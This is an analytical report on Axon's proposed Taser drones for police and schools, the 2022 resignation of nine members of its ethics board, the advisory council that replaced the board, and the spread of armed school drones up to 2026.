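Axon later argued in *Force for Good* (2023) that armed drones already existed and almost all were lethal, so the world needed a less dangerous alternative. It promised never to make a lethal drone. The argument is a reasonable answer to the charge that Axon would be inventing armed drones, but it does not show that police who had no armed drones would be better off with Taser drones. The effect on the industry depended on whether competitors would sell such drones to police anyway, and neither Axon nor the board offered much evidence on that.

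### Axon's estimate of the benefit

In the same 2023 document, Axon used The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings to estimate that police could likely have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them. It also estimated that a better handheld Taser with a longer range could reduce fatal shootings by around 40%, and that handheld and remote devices together might avert up to 72%. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it, so outsiders cannot check how it classified each case.

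Even on Axon's figures, the extra benefit of drones is smaller than 57%. If better handheld Tasers could prevent 40% of fatal shootings and both devices together could prevent 72%, drones would add 32 percentage points, or about 320 lives saved for every 1,000 people killed. That would still be a very large benefit. Axon had also already unveiled a better handheld weapon, the Taser 10, in January 2023, and said it had twice the range of earlier models.

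The 57% figure also describes shootings in which police could have used a drone, and a drone might not have prevented all of them. It would have to arrive in time and hit the person, and clothing can stop a Taser from working. Under the board's design, a supervisor would also have to approve the shot. A study of past shootings also can't measure how many people police might shock with a drone in situations that would otherwise have ended without force.

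In its 2025 annual report, Axon wrote that gun deaths between police and the public had fallen nearly 10% from their peak. It linked the decline to handheld weapons but said it was too early to claim direct causation. One large sheriff's office reported a 42% fall in shootings involving its deputies and credited the Taser 10 and de-escalation training. If handheld Tasers turn out to be preventing shootings on that scale, drones will have fewer left to prevent.

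## Why did nine members resign in June 2022, and what followed?

Nine of the board's twelve members resigned because Axon announced Taser drones for schools after giving them only a few days' notice. They thought the plan was unworkable and objected to the cameras it relied on, but Axon's failure to consult them seems to have mattered most. Axon paused the project the day news of the resignations broke, and three months later it created a new advisory council with a narrower role. Axon does not appear to have sold a Taser drone since. In 2026 another company planned to put drones with pepper gel in at least nine American schools.

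### From Uvalde to the resignations

The board broke up within two weeks of the Uvalde shooting:

- 24 May: A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Police waited more than an hour before moving in.
- Week of 30 May: Axon told the board about its plans for schools, according to the Associated Press reports in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Members begged the company not to go public.
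- 2 June: Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. Shortly afterwards it tweeted the board's unanimous dissent, which called the decision "deeply regrettable".
- 3 June: Smith took questions on Reddit, an online forum. He also told the Associated Press that he hoped the members would not resign.
- 5 June: Board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith announced the pause later that day, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022).
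- 6 June: The nine members published their resignation letter.

Accounts differ on whether the resignations caused the pause. Friedman and colleagues wrote that Axon paused the project in light of the resignations. Smith cited only "feedback" in his statement, but he also expressed regret that some members had "chosen to withdraw", so he knew they were leaving. The members decided to resign before the pause and published their reasons after it.

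The resignations probably had a strong influence on Smith, who was still defending the plan two days earlier. Civil-liberties groups had also put pressure on him. EFF (2022) had urged critics to challenge him on Reddit, and others had attacked the plan.

### Drones in the ceiling

In a press release reprinted by UAS Vision, Axon promised drones that could incapacitate a shooter in less than 60 seconds. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes a concept video in which each drone sat in a ceiling module resembling a smoke detector. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained pilot elsewhere would fly the drone to the attacker.

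The pilot would find the attacker using the school's cameras. Fusus, which had recently partnered with Axon, would connect those cameras to the emergency services, and each camera's owner would decide when to share the video. Fusus's chief executive said that people and AI monitoring the network could identify a threat before anyone fired a shot.

Axon's software would help the pilot aim. An authorised person would still make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it. Smith said on Reddit that the drone might carry up to four Taser darts and a loudspeaker, and could ram the attacker if the darts failed.

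He had described a similar system in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, but Axon had built very little of it. Over the previous year, the company had made computer renderings and tested whether a flying drone could fire Taser darts. It planned a working proof of concept for 2023 and a complete system for 2024.

The school plan was very different from the trial the board had voted against in May. Max Isaacs, the Policing Project lawyer, told Gizmodo that members had imagined police carrying the drone in the back of their cars. A pilot in another building would not meet the board's requirement for an officer at the scene, and getting a supervisor's confirmation within Axon's 60 seconds would be hard.

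### Why the members left

Members knew that Axon could reject their advice, and had written safeguards for the May trial in case the company went ahead with it anyway. "Sometimes the company takes our advice and sometimes it doesn't," Friedman told the Associated Press. He wanted Axon to decide after thoughtful discussion, which he said it had now thrown "out the window".

Nine members resigned, but only eight had voted against the trial, which suggests that they were not simply protesting because they had lost the argument about drones. Mecole Jordan-McBride, who resigned despite having supported the trial, told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and like an emotional response that Smith had not completely thought through. If she was the only supporter to leave, the three members who stayed had all voted for the trial.

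The resignation letter, which the Policing Project published, also objected to the cameras, which would raise surveillance concerns even if the drones worked perfectly. The board had warned Axon for years against persistent real-time surveillance. EFF pointed out that even if schools controlled their own video, the people walking past a camera would have no say. EFF also expected police to use the network far more often for ordinary work than for rare emergencies. Friedman and colleagues cited research finding that schools often use surveillance to punish minor misbehaviour, and that Black students are four times more likely to attend a highly monitored school.

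Many members also thought that Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, earlier that month. Smith told a Reddit user that Axon was "absolutely not" trying to attract investors, although its share price rose on the news. But he had chosen the moment deliberately, telling the Associated Press that if he waited six months, people would "forget this pain" and concentrate much more on what could go wrong. Campaigners for new laws often act soon after a disaster for the same reason, but this is harder to defend in a company that had set up a board to think about what could go wrong.

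Finally, the resigners doubted that the drones could stop a school shooting. Attackers often wear body armour, which Taser darts can't penetrate, and they can shut themselves in a classroom, as the Uvalde gunman did. Friedman called the idea "crackpot" because a drone can't fly through a closed door, and he thought it "insane" to put one in every classroom in America. Jordan-McBride also raised the issue of cost, because nobody knows which school an attacker will choose and so every school would need the system.

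Axon suggested cutting openings in doors, and Smith said the drones could travel through vents. Ramming someone whose armour had stopped the darts might also distract them. Smith seems to have intended wide deployment. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers and thought the system could cost no more than fire suppression does. His cost estimate was a guess, since the product did not exist, and Axon had not shown that a drone could reach an armed person in a school and stop them.

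### Smith's defence

Smith said he went public because the country needed to debate the idea while it was thinking about school safety. He was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde and thought arming teachers was a misguided alternative. He wanted to hear from many people besides his advisers. According to DroneDJ (2022), he also said that nobody should introduce such drones into schools without "rigorous debate and laws that govern their use".

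This is a reasonable argument for a public debate. Twelve experts could not speak for every parent and teacher, and the board had told Axon that the community was its real customer. But Axon could have consulted the board first and held the debate a few weeks or months later. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since even by Axon's most optimistic estimate the product was a couple of years away.

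Smith also complained that the members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions". Axon had asked the board to look at the idea again, and although the long timeline made the announcement unnecessary, it also gave members time to stay and argue. But Axon had gone public before the board could explain its May vote, so members had little reason to expect the company to wait for their advice next time.

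Smith later conceded part of the complaint. According to Gizmodo, he wrote in the blog post announcing the pause that his passion for stopping mass shootings had led Axon to move too quickly.

### Did Axon break its promise?

Friedman and colleagues accused Axon of breaking its promise to consult the board before making such announcements or decisions. The operating principles required Axon only to consult the board before launch and to discuss risky technologies it was considering; they did not mention announcements.

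On 2 June, Axon committed in its press release to "formal product development", which is the start of making a product. It had nothing to sell, and Smith said it might still abandon the idea, so this was not a product launch in the ordinary sense. Axon would have had a good defence if the principles had covered only launches.

Axon's defence is weaker on the duty to discuss technologies under consideration. Smith could say that the board had spent more than a year on Taser drones and had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use. But Axon had accepted the board's decision to study a single use case other than schools, and the board said that the surveillance part of the plan was "wholly new to us".

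A few days' notice gave members time to object to the announcement, but not to work through the plan's benefits and risks or advise on the most ethical way to proceed. Axon had promised both in the principle, so it probably broke its promise, most clearly over the camera network. Axon could still dispute this because the principle set no minimum time for discussion.

### The replacement council

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022, Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it describes as independent. An Axon executive vice president led the council, according to The Markup, whereas the board had an outside chair and outside staff.

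The council's remit is also narrower than the board's. It advises on "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Although the board could not review everything, Axon had promised to bring it any product that raised ethical concerns. When The Markup looked in September 2023, Axon's website had no operating principles for the council.

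The council is less independent than the ethics board was, but it gives affected people more seats, and its membership comes closer to what civil-rights groups demanded in their 2018 open letter. Axon lists eight members in the United States and seven in the United Kingdom, including two men who have been in prison, a retired nurse who lost her son to gun violence, and academics who study technology, policing and race. None of them has a background like that of Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer, or Jennifer Lynch, who directs EFF's surveillance litigation.

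The Markup found that Axon appeared to have removed the board's reports from its website, and that it had published none from the council. Axon later released a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. The next year, it replaced this with a broader publication, the 2024 *Responsible Innovation Report*, which also covers the company's Community Impact Team.

In April 2025, Axon (2025) still described its collaboration with the council as central to its work on responsible products. The company does not seem to have published a dated account of the council's activities since, so the council's present status is unclear. Outsiders also don't know whether the council has considered Taser drones, as Axon did not answer directly when The Markup asked.

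### Shareholders and the law

The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Oregon charity that promotes nonviolent alternatives to conflict, asked investors to vote for a shareholder proposal that Axon stop developing the drones. The foundation said Axon had not sought meaningful input from the ethics board, its Community Advisory Coalition or its vice president of community impact before the announcement. The new council replaced both the ethics board and the coalition.

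The foundation warned that the drones could harm children physically and psychologically, and expose Axon to lawsuits and reputational damage. It also noted that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon replied that remote weapons could save lives by giving police an alternative to guns. The Markup did not report the result of the vote on the proposal, but Axon was still exploring the drones in September 2023.

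Two people who had worked on the board's advice concluded that voluntary ethics was not enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of those who resigned, told The Markup that ethics was good but "law needs to be a backstop". Isaacs called ethics boards "second best" to public regulation. He also wanted companies to prove the benefits they claim, ideally through independent tests.

Smith agreed that armed drones needed laws, and Axon gave the legal framework the same importance as the technology in its press release. The disagreement was largely about timing. Axon wanted to develop the drones while lawmakers worked out the rules, but the members who resigned thought police accountability had to improve first. Axon's approach would give lawmakers a real product to examine, but it would also give the company a financial interest in the rules they wrote.

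### Armed drones since 2022

The pause did not last long. At a conference in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, and Axon said that Taser drones in schools were still an idea and a long way off. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Some of Sky-Hero's machines can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

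Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that it had no Taser drone for sale. It said interest was strongest in areas of public safety where such a drone could save the lives of officers and the public. That sounds closer to the original police proposal than to the school plan. There is no public sign that Axon has sold one since.

Axon will become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada under a $1.2 billion deal of November 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The companies are expanding a "drone as first responder" service, in which police send a drone to an emergency call, often ahead of officers. They had considered a full acquisition, but Skydio will stay independent and Axon's minority stake will carry no votes, Page (2026) reported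 in *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*. Axon will therefore have great influence over which drones police can buy, but it will have no shareholder vote on whether Skydio arms them.

Another company has adopted a plan much like Smith's for schools. Mithril Defense, based in Austin, Texas, makes drones that flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram attackers. Its founder says Uvalde inspired the project. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least nine schools would get the drones that year: five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado. Teachers can activate the drones, and pilots at the company's headquarters fly them, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026).

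Mithril's design addresses some of the resigning members' practical objections. The drones can smash windows and ram an attacker, which does not require getting a dart through body armour. Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 students, planned to install 39 of them, so a pilot would probably have one near any attacker. The company says it aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. But in May, Blad (2026) called the approach "yet-unproven", and arriving quickly does not guarantee that pepper gel or a collision will stop someone with a gun.

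The board had worried that Axon would make armed drones seem normal and draw in less careful competitors. Axon held back its own school drones, but those of a competitor, Mithril, have spread anyway. Mithril's drones carry no Taser, however, and American police still have no Axon drone that does.
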